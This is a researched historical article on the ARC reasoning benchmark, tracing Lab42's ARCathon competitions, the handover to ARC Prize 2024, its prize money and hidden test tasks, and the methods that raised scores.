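# From Lab42's ARCathon to ARC Prize 2024: the handover and Lab42's continuing role

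## ARC and its competitions up to 2023

ARCathon was a programming competition that Lab42, a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory in Davos, Switzerland, ran in 2022 and 2023 with the AI researcher François Chollet. Contestants wrote programs to solve the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark that Chollet published in 2019. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which replaced ARCathon and used the same puzzles but offered much more prize money. The benchmark was renamed ARC-AGI that year (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors.

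### The puzzles

Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the deep learning library Keras, wanted to know whether a program can solve a problem it has never seen. Deep learning systems of the time did well on narrow tasks but generalised poorly, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* presents the benchmark as a direct response to that gap. Each ARC task shows a handful of paired grids of coloured cells, with a single rule that turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to draw the output for a new input grid.

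ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy task small enough to print. Each number stands for a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and the slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In the first example a single cell has colour 1, and the output is solid 1. The other two examples do the same with 4 and 6. So the rule is to find the one coloured cell and paint the whole grid that colour. On the test input this gives 8 8 / 8 8, which is correct. No example contains colour 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right, so a program that had only memorised the examples would have no basis for an answer.

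Real tasks are bigger than the toy task. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, two Lab42 researchers, Pfister and Jud (2025), describe grids of one to thirty cells in each direction, with ten possible colours and rules that draw only on "core knowledge", such as the existence of objects and basic arithmetic and geometry. A rule might swap one colour for another or mirror the grid. Scoring is all or nothing, so in the toy task the answer 8 8 / 8 0 earns zero even though three of its four cells are right.

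*Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a September 2022 article by the Swiss digital industry's association, Swico, included an ARC task with the rule "fill with yellow the areas that green encloses". It also included a Python program of more than twenty lines that applies this rule. The program starts outside the grid, spreads through every neighbouring cell it can reach without crossing green, and paints the cells it could not reach yellow. It solves this task but is useless for the next one, which has a different rule.

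ARC has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public, half for training and half for evaluation. A programmer could write a small program for each public task, or train a model on the answers, and a high score on those tasks would then measure the preparation. Scoring therefore needs unpublished tasks, and Chollet held back the other 200. According to Lab42's *What is ARC?*, a page on the site where visitors could draw new tasks, 100 of those formed the test for the 2020 competition and were used again in the later ones. Each task a program solves adds about one percentage point to its score.

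People find most ARC tasks fairly easy, but the figures given at the time were imprecise. Swico's article put most people at between 80 and 100 percent, while articles from Lab42's circle gave averages of 85 and later 80 percent. *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, published in May 2023, reported that there were no known published large-scale experiments testing people on the corpus. The gap between people and programs was certainly wide, but nobody had properly measured it.

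### The Kaggle contest of 2020

Chollet expected existing methods to do badly on ARC, and he tested this in 2020 with a three-month contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on a later version of the benchmark, states that 913 teams competed for a prize pool of $20,000. A program could make three guesses at each test grid, and only one had to be correct.

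A contestant with the username icecuber won with a score of about 20 percent (20.6 on Lab42's page, 21 in Pfister and Jud). The winning method was brute-force program search. The programmer writes a library of small grid operations by hand, such as rotating or mirroring, and the computer tries huge numbers of combinations until one turns every example input into its example output. It then runs that combination on the test input.

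In its history of the competition, ARC Prize treats the low score as the first strong evidence that Chollet was on the right track. I think that's fair but incomplete, because a program solved a fifth of the hidden tasks without learning anything, which is an awkward result for a test of intelligence.

The winners' code was available afterwards, and others began to combine it. Two programs that each solve about twenty tasks do not solve the same twenty, so pooling their answers gives a better score than either gets alone. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reports about 31 percent for an ensemble of the two winning programs, while Swico's article gives the record as 29 percent in September 2022. Recombined code from 2020 had therefore reached roughly 30 percent before anyone entered an ARCathon, and later scores should be compared with that figure.

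### Lab42

Lab42 (2022) announced its opening in a German-language press release on 25 May 2022, during that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, and opened on 1 July. Its founder, the Swiss technology entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann, was already president of the Mindfire Foundation, which operated the laboratory. According to Mindfire's *AI for science*, the foundation is a non-profit established in 2017 to develop human-level AI. In May 2018 it brought people from several countries to Davos for an event called Mission-1, which led to the idea for Lab42. The group also includes a company, Mindfire AG, established in 2019 to "gamify AI".

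The stated goal was an "artificial scientist", a creative machine that can think, learn quickly from any available information and speed up research in fields from medicine to economics. Swico's article reported plans to recruit hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts. *Lab42*, an undated profile by the association Academia Raetica, which promotes research in the canton of Graubünden, lists a staff of seven. Besides ARCathon, Lab42 and Mindfire offered online games, essay competitions, workshops and summer schools. The press release also mentions an independent advisory board and an in-house ethics team.

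These documents set out large ambitions but contain little technical method. The competitions seem to have been the method, posing a hard problem publicly in the hope that somebody outside the big laboratories would have a new idea. ARC suited this well because Lab42 wanted to break with techniques that need enormous amounts of data, and an ARC task supplies about three examples. Mindfire had also adopted Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation.

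### ARCathon 2022

The May press release invited people to register for an "ARC-2 Challenge" and promised to engrave the names of the most successful participants in stone in the Swiss Alps. By September the contest had become ARCathon, on the original ARC tasks. Swico's article is the fullest description of how it was supposed to work:

- Entry was free from 1 September 2022, for teams of two to five people. At least one had to be able to program, though Lab42 offered to supply programmers to a team with a promising idea and no coder.
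- Teams could send their code to Lab42 at any time. Lab42 tested it on the 100 secret tasks and published the best success rates, which qualified teams for prizes.
- Promising algorithms would belong to the public, as open source.
- The target was 42 percent, against the standing record of 29.

Swico advertised this as a Switzerland-wide contest between organisations, with companies and school classes among the expected entrants. The actual contest was smaller and more international, with 118 teams from 47 countries by ARC Prize's count. Michael Hodel, a student at ETH Zurich, came first. Academia Raetica's *Lab42* (2023), a newspaper article by Daniela Suter, Mindfire's head of operations, lists Mirus Software AG, a Davos company, in second place and a Danish iOS developer in third. Lab42 evidently did not require teams of two, since the student and the developer each entered alone.

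Neither ARC Prize nor Suter gives Hodel's winning score, but Suter reports that Lab42 and Hodel afterwards pushed the record above 30 percent, "also by combining existing solutions". *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a list of resources that enthusiasts keep, has the ensemble solving 31 of the 100 hidden tasks and Hodel's own programming language for ARC solving 6. Hodel had written solutions to all 400 public training tasks in that language. The list is not an official record, but if its numbers are right, they are strong evidence for keeping test tasks secret. They also suggest that most of the new record came from older code.

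No entry came close to the 42 percent target. ARC Prize recounts that the winner, Hodel, received a trophy at the Swiss Global AI Awards in Davos, after Kaufmann had honoured Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The ceremony took place in the historic town hall during the World Economic Forum of January 2023, before about fifty guests, according to the Zurich University of Applied Sciences' *Global Swiss AI Award presented to Demis Hassabis, CEO of DeepMind*, which does not mention ARCathon. Mindfire, the foundation behind Lab42 and ARCathon, also organises the award and its jury, according to its *Global Swiss AI Award*.

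*ARC-AGI-3* puts the prizes at $100,000 for each of the two ARCathons. Neither that report nor the Swiss articles record who funded the prizes, how Lab42 divided the money or how much it paid out. Swico's article mentions only "interesting prizes". It states the open-source rule as a general principle and does not make publication a condition of payment, though Hodel's ensemble is public.

### ARCathon 2023

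The second edition drew more than twice as many teams as the first, over 265 from 65 countries, and ended in a tie. Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia, competing as Team SM, and Jack Cole, as MindsAI, both reached 30 percent on the private evaluation set. Despite the larger field, the top score did not improve, since Lab42 and Hodel had already passed 30 percent the winter before.

The tied entrants used different methods. *Awesome ARC* lists a published ensemble by Kazeminia, credited with solving 31 hidden tasks, which continued the approach behind the earlier records. ARC Prize's guide warns that such combinations are unlikely to generalise beyond the public tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on the following year's competition, identifies Cole and Mohamed Osman's work in 2023 as the first use of test-time training known to its authors. In this method, a language model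 already trained on ARC-like puzzles makes extra variants of a new task's few examples and adjusts its own weights on them before answering. Kaufmann had told Swico a year earlier that the usual deep learning approaches had demonstrably failed on ARC. He was right about those approaches, but this variant drew level with the best ensembles in 2023 and had much more room to improve.

### Chollet's part and Lab42's

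Chollet contributed the benchmark, including the hidden tasks needed to run a contest. Lab42's page calls the original ARC "the work of a single person". Chollet was also a name AI researchers knew, and the project used it in its publicity. The press release of May 2022 quotes Chollet alongside Kaufmann, and Lab42's press office handled interview requests for both.

Lab42 ran the ARCathon, registering teams, testing their entries, publishing the results and arranging a ceremony for the winner. Since teams sent their code to Davos for testing, Lab42 must have been trusted with the 100 hidden tasks, as Kaggle had been in 2020. The division of labour is otherwise unclear, and the sources describe it differently. *ARC-AGI-3* names Lab42 as host of the ARCathons, while ARC Prize's history names Chollet and Lab42 as joint hosts of the 2022 edition. ARC Prize's guide refers to an "original ARCathon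 competition in 2020 hosted by Lab42", which cannot be right, because Lab42 did not open until 2022.

In February 2024 Lab42 was still presenting the competition as its own. Academia Raetica's *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), co-written by Pfister, says Lab42 "has launched the ARCathon" and credits Chollet with the corpus it uses. By then the two partners were also collecting tasks from the public for a successor, ARC 2.

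## How ARC Prize replaced ARCathon, and what Lab42 did in it

The plan for a larger competition came from outside Davos. Mike Knoop had co-founded Zapier, whose software lets people who can't program automate work between applications. He ran its product and engineering teams until 2022, when a paper on "chain of thought" prompting, which gets a language model to work through a problem in steps, changed his mind about what such models could do. He gave up his executive job to do AI research at Zapier, and wanted to know whether the field was on course for general intelligence.

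Mike Knoop recalls hearing Chollet talk about ARC in 2020 and then putting it aside, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, recorded two weeks after the launch. When he went back to it, he expected scores to have reached human level, as they had on most other benchmarks. They hadn't, and improvement was slowing. Knoop said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize* in July 2024 that this slowdown was why he got involved and tried to "blow up the prize pool". Lab42 already had a prize pool for ARC.

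Knoop also informally surveyed friends and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area about ARC. About nine in ten knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten had heard of the benchmark, and perhaps half of those confused it with other tests called ARC. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) likewise says ARC had a "small devoted fan base" before the prize and little recognition elsewhere in AI. Two ARCathons had drawn entrants from dozens of countries but had evidently not made ARC well known among the people Knoop asked.

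When Knoop first met Chollet in person, in 2024, he asked why ARC wasn't better known. Chollet answered that it was too hard. A benchmark becomes known when somebody makes progress on it and publishes, others cite the paper, and more researchers join in, but there had been very little progress on ARC to publish. Knoop thought that a shortage of ideas was holding the field back, and that a large prize would attract more people who might have some.

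### The new team and the launch

Knoop recruited Bryan Landers and Greg Kamradt, who had once interviewed him about Zapier's use of AI, to run the competition. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt writes that Knoop first talked enthusiastically to him about ARC in early 2024, when Kamradt did not know what it was. Knoop later messaged him to say that he was starting a $1 million competition, that Chollet was already on board and that he needed someone to run it.

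ARC Prize was modelled on the Scroll Prize, through which the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had paid people to read carbonised Roman scrolls from scans. Kamradt concluded from it that prize money can attract people who would otherwise never have taken part. Gross also advised the team to treat ARC Prize like a startup, and they did, with a website designed to turn visitors into subscribers and a dashboard to track them.

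The jobs Kamradt lists for the team include much of what Lab42 had done for ARCathon, and many others. Landers built the website. The team wrote a technical guide, cleaned up the dataset, tested new commercial models, checked results for a public leaderboard, ran the Discord server and toured universities. Kaggle provided the platform for the main contest. Kamradt describes a team of four (Knoop, Chollet, Landers and himself) and does not mention Lab42.

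ARC Prize opened on 11 June 2024 and closed on 10 November, according to *ARC Prize 2024*. In a post on 12 June, ARC Prize (2024) reported 15,000 visits to the website, 700 entrants on Kaggle and 70 submissions in roughly the first day. Thirty teams were on the leaderboard, and the top score was 18 percent.

The stated reason for the launch was that progress towards AGI had stalled. The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reported that Chollet wanted to steer research back towards general intelligence. Knoop argued that the leading laboratories had all bet on larger language models and that commercial competition had led them to stop publishing their methods, so newcomers with different ideas had little to build on and little encouragement.

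Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, did not accept the premise. He had used language models intensively for three years and thought their progress in reasoning was unmistakable, though he agreed that their trouble with ARC puzzles mattered. Knoop's evidence is also weaker than he made it sound. If only one or two researchers in ten had heard of ARC, its flat scores could reflect a lack of effort as easily as a lack of ideas. The best score on the hidden tasks rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the five-month contest, which suggests that lack of effort was at least part of the explanation.

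### How ARCathon ended

Lab42 had expected to keep running the competition. Its page for ARC 2 named Chollet and Lab42 as hosts and promised a yearly competition until a program solved more than 90 percent of the hidden tasks. Lab42 was still publicising ARCathon at the end of February 2024. By mid-May Knoop's team was working on its website, since according to the post of 12 June the job took hundreds of hours over the previous month. Lab42's plans for the competition probably changed between those dates, although Knoop and Chollet may have been talking earlier.

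Lab42 seems never to have announced the change or given a reason for it. The clearest statement is in *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, the enthusiasts' list of resources, where a note beside the old ARCathon address reads "ARCathon is now ARC Prize." The note is good evidence of how contestants understood the change, but Lab42 did not write it. The day after the launch, Knoop used similar language when he compared the new limits on computing power with those of "the previous version of ARC Prize". He must have meant ARCathon, because he went on to discuss the 2023 record. ARC Prize's later history of itself gives Lab42 less credit. It describes Knoop and Chollet teaming up to create the 2024 competition, and its entry for that year does not mention Lab42.

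The most likely reasons for the handover are practical. Knoop had ten times the money. He also wanted many entrants, and ARCathon's method of having teams send their code to Davos for testing did not suit a large contest. The 2024 contest received about 117 entries a day for five months, which would have been a heavy load for a laboratory with seven staff, even with most of the testing automated. The benchmark was also Chollet's, and once he had joined Knoop, a rival ARCathon would have lacked the person whose name gave it standing. All of this is inference, and it leaves open whether Lab42 was glad to give up the competition.

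### Lab42's part in the 2024 competition

In autumn 2024 the ARC Prize home page carried the line "Presented by Infinite Monkey Lab42", and further down it joined the names Infinite Monkey and Lab42 with an ampersand. Presenter is the only formal title that Lab42 held in the new competition, and the page does not explain what a presenter did.

The same page names only Knoop and Chollet as hosts, not Lab42. So does the post of 12 June, which also identifies the organisation behind the competition as a non-profit called ARC Prize Inc. In its citation for the competition, *ARC Prize 2024* lists Knoop and Chollet as hosts and puts Landers and Kamradt in charge of operations. Kaggle had taken over the practical hosting work that Lab42 did for ARCathon.

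Lab42 did not fund the competition either. Knoop wrote on 12 June that he had "personally put $1M into the prize pool". In a foreword to the January 2025 post announcing the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize, 2025), Knoop and Chollet stated that the competition had been "exclusively funded by us so far". Kamradt called the team self-funded in the same post. "Exclusively" seems to rule out money from Lab42, though Lab42 could still have helped in kind if it kept paying its staff while they worked on the handover.

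Infinite Monkey's role is less clear, because neither ARC Prize's posts nor the interviews with Knoop identify it. If the founders paid for everything, then either they paid through Infinite Monkey or it was a presenter that contributed no money. The first seems more likely because Knoop was paying, but this is a guess.

There is better evidence that people from Lab42 helped. In its December post on the winners, ARC Prize (2024) thanks Rolf Pfister, Oliver Schmid and Hansueli Jud for "expertise and support in facilitating a smooth transition", and credits them with significant contributions to the bigger contest and to work on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the benchmark. Pfister was Lab42's research director, according to Academia Raetica (2024). The technical report has a similar acknowledgment that also names Pascal Kaufmann, Lab42's founder. Acknowledgments tend to be kind, and these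 come from the side that took over, but they credit particular people with particular work, which courtesy alone did not require.

Jud, a member of Lab42, is also credited in the citation for the Kaggle competition, as Pfister and Jud reproduce it. The full list is Chollet, Knoop, Landers, Kamradt, Jud, Reade and Howard. Pfister, Schmid and Kaufmann are not on it. Reade is also in the citation for the 2020 contest, two years before Lab42 opened, so the later list evidently includes both the organisers and people who had worked on Kaggle's side before. The citation doesn't specify what each person did.

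Lab42 was a named presenter whose staff helped with the handover and the next benchmark. "Sponsor" is the wrong word for Lab42 because it implies money; Sequoia Capital's interviewer correctly used it for Knoop. "Adviser" would be a fair description of Lab42's help, though none of these documents uses that title for Lab42, and Jud's place in the citation suggests something more hands-on than advice.

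### The million dollars

ARC Prize advertised itself as a competition worth more than $1 million. The home page of autumn 2024 listed five amounts under the heading "Win Prizes", which add up to slightly more than that. Competitors could win only the first two. The right-hand column below comes from the awards in the December post.

| Part of the budget | Advertised | Awarded to competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
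| Grand prize | $600,000 | $0 |
| Progress prizes | $125,000 | $137,500, including runners-up |
| ARC-AGI-Pub, the second leaderboard | $150,000 | $0 |
| Benchmark improvement | $75,000 | not a prize |
| Events | $75,000 | not a prize |
| Total | $1,025,000 | $137,500 |

The grand prize required a score of 85 percent on the hidden tasks. Knoop put the prize at $500,000 on The Cognitive Revolution four weeks into the contest, and it had risen to $600,000 by the autumn. At the launch, the organisers equated 85 percent with average human performance on the public evaluation tasks. A reader pointed out that the published research had tested people only on the public training tasks, which are easier. Knoop corrected the claim within a day and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". He and his colleagues had considered targets as high as 95 to 100 percent, but chose 85 because it was high enough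 to count as a solution while allowing for flaws in the benchmark.

The $150,000 was for a leaderboard that allowed commercial models such as GPT-4o, which Kaggle's ban on internet access kept out of the main contest. Knoop described the money to Sequoia Capital as a fund for reproducing results. According to the December post, the leaderboard had no prizes that year. The events money presumably helped pay for the autumn university tour of 14 AI programmes.

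Competitors could have won $725,000 in total, a figure that Pfister and Jud also give. This is a little over seven times the $100,000 of an ARCathon. Some people complained at the launch that even a million dollars was tiny next to the value of a real breakthrough. Knoop answered that the prize was meant to raise awareness, and that a fairly small sum could do this.

No team came near 85 percent, so nobody won the grand prize. Five teams shared $50,000 for their scores, with $25,000 for first place, $10,000 for second and $5,000 for each of the other three. The paper awards were larger in total, with $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000 for the three winners and $2,500 for each of five runners-up. The total in the January post is only $125,000 because it leaves out the runners-up, while the figure in ARC Prize's history is "more than $125K". The published awards add up to $137,500, or about 13 percent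 of the advertised budget.

That is only somewhat more than an ARCathon offered. Lab42's actual payments have not come to light, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but if it paid out its full $100,000 in 2023, the 2024 competitors collectively received 37.5 percent more. Over five times as many teams were competing for that money. The million dollars gave most entrants a reason to notice the contest, but they were never likely to earn money from it.

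But ARC Prize spent its money differently. Papers received $87,500 of the $137,500, and the largest award went to a paper on combining two ways of solving the puzzles, writing a program that expresses the rule and predicting the output grid directly. This fits Knoop's view that the field lacked ideas. A prize for scores alone would have rewarded whoever tuned an existing method best. MindsAI, the team with the highest score, received nothing for it because it chose not to publish its code.

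### Who took part

In ARC Prize 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, or about twelve each. That was more than five times as many teams as in the last ARCathon, which drew a little over 265, a figure Knoop rounded up to 300.

The move back to Kaggle may well have raised the number of teams as much as the million-dollar prize pool did. The 2020 Kaggle contest attracted 913 teams with a pool of only $20,000, and ARC Prize 2024 attracted 57 percent more with a pool some fifty times larger. Kaggle has a ready audience of people who enter machine learning contests for practice or standing, whereas Lab42 ran ARCathon on its own site and had to find entrants itself. The two changes came together, along with heavy publicity and much greater public interest in AI than in 2020, so nobody can use these figures to separate their effects.

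The money and publicity probably had more effect on who worked on the puzzles. Knoop thought nearly all the 2023 ARCathon teams were individuals or outsiders, with backgrounds in fields such as mechanical engineering, video game programming and physics, and he expected the breakthrough to come from someone like that. By December 2024, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC, and several large corporate laboratories had told it about their own efforts. The organisers called the startups the big surprise of the year. They also conceded that their prizes suited such companies badly, since a firm with investors may prefer to keep a good method secret.

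## What carried over: the hidden test tasks and the competitors

ARC Prize took over the 100 unpublished tasks of the private evaluation set, which Kaggle had used to score the 2020 contest and Lab42 had used for both ARCathons. In its December post, ARC Prize confirmed that the set had not changed since 2019. The tasks seem sound. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that two people who tried them early on solved 97 and 98 percent.

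### How many hidden tasks there are

Published counts give the original benchmark 900, 1,000 or 1,100 tasks. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) counts 900, made up of the 800 public tasks and a private set of 100. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) counts 1,000 because it also includes the semi-private set, a further 100 tasks that ARC Prize introduced in mid-2024. Pfister and Jud count 1,100, made up of the 800 public tasks, two private sets of 100, one of which they say has never been used, and a semi-private set of 100 newly made tasks.

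Pfister and Jud are probably right, since both worked at Lab42. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (July 2024) called the semi-private set "new", though that could just mean new to the public. Chollet and colleagues also write that some candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 came from "previously unused reserves", which fits a leftover set from 2019. The competition scores don't depend on which count is right, because they all come from the one private set.

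ARC Prize needed the semi-private set for commercial models because testing one means sending the tasks to another company's servers. It still keeps a separate set for this. Scores on the semi-private set don't belong in the competition record. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, entrants on the second leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on computing, about 1,000 times the Kaggle allowance. OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 percent on the semi-private set in late 2024, at an estimated $20,000 per task.

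### The rules around the tasks

Two contests with the same tasks can still differ in difficulty. A program allowed three guesses at each puzzle will do at least as well as the same program allowed two, and a program that can run all night may beat one that must stop after a couple of hours.

| | ARCathon | ARC Prize 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses per test grid | 3 | 2 |
| Internet access | none | none |
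| Running time | uncertain, possibly 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Hardware | uncertain, possibly one P100 | one P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor |
| Submissions | at any time | 5 a day, later 3 |

The ARCathon column is partly a reconstruction. In February 2024, shortly before ARC Prize replaced ARCathon, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote that the competition allowed up to three predictions and ran on an offline system with "significant resource constraints". Ferré, who competed under both organisers, notes that ARC Prize lowered the limit to two predictions.

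The two-hour figure comes from Cole and Osman (2025), *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, the MindsAI team's account of its own method. They give it as the limit for their tests on the private set but don't say which contest it applied to. Two hours can't be the limit for ARC Prize 2024, so it may well be Lab42's.

These differences have opposite effects on the test's difficulty. Losing a guess makes it harder. Guillermo Barbadillo, who took second prize in 2024, measured the effect of a second guess on public ARC tasks. *Solution Summary* reports that it raised accuracy from 60 to 70 percent when the program chose its answers by voting. A third guess would presumably add less.

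Extra time makes the test easier, especially for a program that trains itself on each puzzle before answering. Twelve hours for 100 tasks allows about seven minutes per task, while two hours allows 72 seconds. If Lab42's limit really was two hours, some of the improvement in 2024 came from longer runs.

### The record from 2020 to 2024

| When | Best score (%) | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 20.6 | icecuber's program search |
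| September 2022 | 29 | combined programs from 2020 |
| April 2023 | 31 | combined programs from 2020 |
| Early 2024 | 34 | Jack Cole |
| June 2024 | 39 | Cole, Osman and Hodel |
| November 2024 | 55.5 | MindsAI, the same three |

The table omits the ARCathons' winning scores because neither was a record. *The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, a paper on another solver, reports that the 2022 winner scored 6 percent, the same score *Awesome ARC* lists for Michael Hodel's own program.

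Sources put the state of the art at the end of the ARCathon period at 30, 33 or 34 percent. The 30 is the official result of ARCathon 2023. Lab42 kept its leaderboard open afterwards, and by early 2024 Cole had solved 34 of the hidden tasks. The chart in *ARC Prize 2024* shows 34.3 percent, which is impossible with 100 all-or-nothing tasks. The chart may count test grids instead, since some tasks have more than one. 35 correct grids out of 102 would give 34.3 percent, and 21 out of 102 would give icecuber's 20.6. The 33 is ARC Prize's starting point for 2024. It differs from Cole's 34 by only one task and may be the same result under slightly different scoring.

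The record score rose by about 14 points between 2020 and early 2024, mostly through recombining old code, so Chollet and colleagues understate the rise when they write that scores "hovered around 34%" in that period.

The pace did change in 2024. Cole's team set the 39 percent record within eleven days of the launch, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024). That is very little time to develop a new method, so ARC Prize's first record must have come largely from ARCathon work, perhaps helped by the longer running time. The remaining 16.5 points came later in the contest, and ARC Prize deserves much more of the credit for those.

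Cole and Osman report a best 2024 score of 58 percent. The official figure is 55.5 percent, and the best score with published code was 53.5 percent.

### What a score on 100 tasks can show

Suppose the 100 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks Chollet might have written. If a program would solve a fraction *p* of that larger pool, its score on the sample has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is roughly how much the score would typically change with a different sample of 100. For a score of 30 percent, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent range is 21 to 39 percent.

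The choice between 30, 33 and 34 therefore hardly matters, and neither does the order of the 2024 prizewinners below first place, who scored 40, 40, 37 and 37. But chance is a poor explanation for the rise from 34.3 to 55.5. That is a difference of 21.2 points, and its standard error would be about 7 points if the two programs had faced separate samples of tasks. They faced the same tasks, so the selection of tasks affected both scores and the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

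Reuse of the tasks is a more serious worry. Entrants never see the hidden tasks, but they see their scores, and each score reveals a little about which programs do well on them. If a team submits twenty equally good versions of a program, and their scores scatter by about two tasks around the average, the best will score nearly four tasks above average. Keeping that version raises the team's score, but the gain would vanish on a fresh set of tasks.

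Chollet and colleagues estimate that organisers have given out 10,000 scores on these 100 tasks over the four competitions. That looks low, because ARC Prize 2024 alone received 17,789 entries, although many of those may have crashed without producing a score. The ARCathons had fewer than 400 team entries in total, so most of the leakage probably happened after the handover.

By early July 2024 the organisers had cut the daily limit from five submissions to three, and ARC Prize gave preventing overfitting as a reason. The new limit was still generous. Barbadillo had 30 hours a week on Kaggle's graphics processors for experiments, while three submissions a day came to 36 hours of computing daily. *Solution Summary* explains that this made it much easier to test the method by submitting it. Doing so was within the rules and sensible for a contestant, but repeated feedback of this kind makes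 a hidden test less reliable.

Fortunately there is a check. Chollet and colleagues also ran the first-prize programs of 2020 and 2024 on the semi-private set, which few contestants had been able to tune against:

| Program | Private set (%) | Semi-private set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| icecuber, 2020 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| the ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5 | 56.0 |

The 2024 winners scored slightly higher on the semi-private set than on the private set, though their score should have dropped if they had mainly adapted to the private tasks. ARC Prize concedes that the two sets may differ in difficulty, but icecuber's program did worse on the semi-private set, so that set wasn't obviously easier. This is good evidence that most of the improvement since 2020 is real. It doesn't directly test the rise across the handover, because there is no comparable semi-private score for Cole's program of early 2024.

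*ARC Prize 2024* treats a score as overfit when the public and semi-private results differ by more than ten percentage points. By that rule, the second-placed entry on the leaderboard for commercial models was overfit, since it scored 62.8 percent on the public tasks and 47.5 percent on the semi-private ones.

Another problem with the tasks as a measure of intelligence is that nearly half of them could be solved by methods that Chollet does not regard as intelligent. When the organisers reviewed the 2020 contest, they found that the teams had between them solved 49 of the 100 private tasks, and that the successful programs mostly used some form of brute-force search. No single program came close to 49, and none could have, because a program gets only a few guesses and has no means of picking out the right answer from all the teams' answers.

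The ensembles that reached 31 percent were solving tasks from the 49 that programs could already solve in 2020. Cole used a very different method, but the 34 percent could in principle have come entirely from the same 49. MindsAI's 55.5 percent included at least six tasks that no team had solved in 2020, and probably more, since MindsAI is unlikely to have solved all of the 49. The advance in 2024 was therefore real on the test as it stood, but a score in the thirties was always weaker evidence of general reasoning than it appeared.

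### Where the ARCathon competitors went

Cole and Osman were the most successful of the competitors who moved from ARCathon to ARC Prize. Hodel, who won ARCathon 2022, joined them, and they say he contributed significantly to the team's success in 2024.

Hodel also helped their rivals. Besides his programming language for ARC, he had published RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Each task comes with only about three examples, far fewer than a neural network needs, so RE-ARC was useful to anyone training one. Barbadillo used it for the entry that took second prize.

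That entry also used 50 tasks by Simon Strandgaard, whose ARCathon-era program had solved 8 of the 100 hidden tasks. ARC Prize thanked him for his "exceptional role as a community ambassador" and for his open-source work. It also said that earlier ARCathon entrants had helped newcomers get up to speed quickly.

Simon Ouellette, another ARCathon competitor, won $2,500 as a runner-up in the paper awards for a paper on using a neural network to guide the search for a program, taking the target output into account. Ferré also continued with program search and improved from 2 percent at ARCathon 2022 to 7 percent in ARC Prize 2024, despite having one fewer guess.

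Ouellette's award seems to be the only prize money that went to a known ARCathon competitor in 2024. The five teams that won money for their scores were the ARChitects, Barbadillo, alijs, William Wu and PoohAI. They were probably newcomers to the contest, since ARC Prize doesn't include them among the ARCathon competitors it thanks by name, though that list is short.

Someone from Lab42 may have looked after these competitors too. Both early newsletters are signed by "Oliver" from the ARC Prize team. Kamradt's team of four had no Oliver, so this was perhaps Lab42's Oliver Schmid.

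### How test-time training spread

The newcomers did well largely by adopting test-time training, a method from ARCathon that Cole and Osman describe. In the toy task where one coloured cell fills the whole grid, the program would hide the answer to the third example, so that 0 0 / 6 0 becomes a practice question with the known answer 6 6 / 6 6. It would then make many variants by swapping colours throughout, rotating or flipping the grids and shuffling the examples. After training briefly on these variants, it would attempt the real test grid.

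They combine this with voting. The program solves rotated and flipped copies of the puzzle, turns its answers back to the original orientation and picks the most common one. This helps because a puzzle has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so correct answers tend to agree. The numbers below are their percentage scores on the private set.

| Model | Neither technique | Voting | Voting and test-time training |
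| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, full training | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about a tenth of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Small, about a tenth of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Test-time training tripled the medium model's score. The large model scored higher than the medium model before test-time training but much lower afterward, apparently because its earlier training had used far less material.

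Ferré's objection is based on that dependence on earlier training. Models of this kind train on enormous numbers of artificial ARC-like puzzles, and some may resemble the hidden ones so closely that the model retrieves a solution instead of working one out. Cole and Osman reply that the training mostly teaches general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example. Their table gives them some support, because a model that had effectively seen the hidden puzzles should have solved more than 5 percent of them without extra training. But a little extra training might help the model retrieve a memorized solution, so the table doesn't rule out Ferré's objection.

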